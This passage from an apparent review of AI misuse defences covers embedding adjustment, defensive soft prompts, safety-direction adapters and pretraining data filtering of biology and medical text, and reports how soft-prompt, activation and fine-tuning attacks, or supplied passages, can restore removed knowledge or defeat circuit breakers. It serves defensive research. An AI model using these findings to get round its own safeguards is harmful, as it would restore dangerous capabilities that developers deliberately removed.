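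These results are less impressive than they look, because the same service guides the adjustment and evaluates the outcome. An output filter that blocked every response the service flagged would also leave no flagged responses, including for Gemma. Unlike blocking, adjusting the embeddings may still give the user a useful, harmless answer. Either system would let through harm that the service fails to recognise.

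Saglam and Kalogerias tested the method only on text prompts, so nobody knows whether it could counteract a soft prompt. It would also conflict with some of the checks on vectors described earlier. The adjusted vectors stay nearest to their original tokens, so software that replaces every vector with the nearest token would undo the protection. An operator who wanted both would have to run the replacement before the adjustment.

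Saglam and Kalogerias also describe an earlier method, DRO, that trains a defensive soft prompt in advance and adds it to every request. The prompt uses the same mechanism as an attack but shifts the model's activations towards refusal instead of away from it.

An operator can try to restore refusals that a model has lost through ordinary fine-tuning. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes a method that extracts a safety direction from the original assistant and adds it to fine-tuned versions as a small, removable change to the weights. On eight models derived from Llama 3.2 1B, safety scores had fallen by an average of 4.9 points, and the method raised them by 8.5. Across safety, cyber misuse, unnecessary refusals and general ability, it recovered about 55% of the overall loss. On models derived from Qwen3 1.7B, it recovered about 36%, with a sharper trade-off between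 safety and usefulness.

Han and Takahashi do not claim that their patch withstands an attacker who knows about it or has access to the weights.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Soft prompts and fine-tuning can't bring out knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats in the training data. They measured the effect with questions on related but harmless biology.

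The filter first searched each document for terms on a list and cleared about 92% of the documents. The strictest version discarded the rest, while another used a small classifier to decide which documents to keep in the final stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

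The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as defences added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly made circuit breakers ineffective.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran an attack much like a universal soft prompt, training changes to the model's activations on some questions and testing them on others. It worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. They suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Such tricks can raise scores well above chance, since always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option benchmark. Adding circuit breakers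 to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone puts in its input. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breakers stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. The researchers point out that a person who can find such a passage may not need the model much.

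Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later tried to filter more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. For a given loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced ability in biology less than removing documents did.

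Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion weights. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. These ratios describe how little the model learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning can restore the lost ability with far less computation than one might expect from them. Rathi and Radford found their models ten times as resistant to such fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

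Rathi and Radford found that models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This is evidence against the idea that a model needs to know about a subject to refuse questions about it.

In the most recent of these studies, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and also used some of them to suppress medical knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical research papers it took to lower each model's loss on such papers to that of an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

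| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, fine-tuning took about 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with document filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, but the researchers used gentler suppression for the largest model, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. The side effects were modest. With suppression, the largest model's loss on biology questions was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for document filtering.

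The attack still required only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to pretrain the largest model. With further fine-tuning, the suppressed models were no better than the token-filtered ones at resisting a return of medical question-answering ability.

The results also seem to conflict with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, but the two studies probably measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text. To answer questions correctly, it needs particular facts, which may take many more documents to learn. The models also differed in size and subject, so the token counts are not a general estimate of how much training it takes to undo a filter.

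Developers already filter training data for biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Evo 2 and ESM3-open were trained without certain viral data, and that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded data improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody could tell how much the filtering had achieved because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. The study therefore compares protein models trained with different levels of filtering.

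Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot help with models that are already public. It works better against harms that require specialised technical knowledge, because that knowledge comes from a fairly small set of documents. It is less suited to harms like threatening letters, which a model can write using only ordinary English.

O'Brien and colleagues have publicly released filtered and unfiltered models. For harms that do depend on specialised knowledge, researchers could use these models to run the control for supplied knowledge proposed earlier, with harmless biology questions instead of invented authors.
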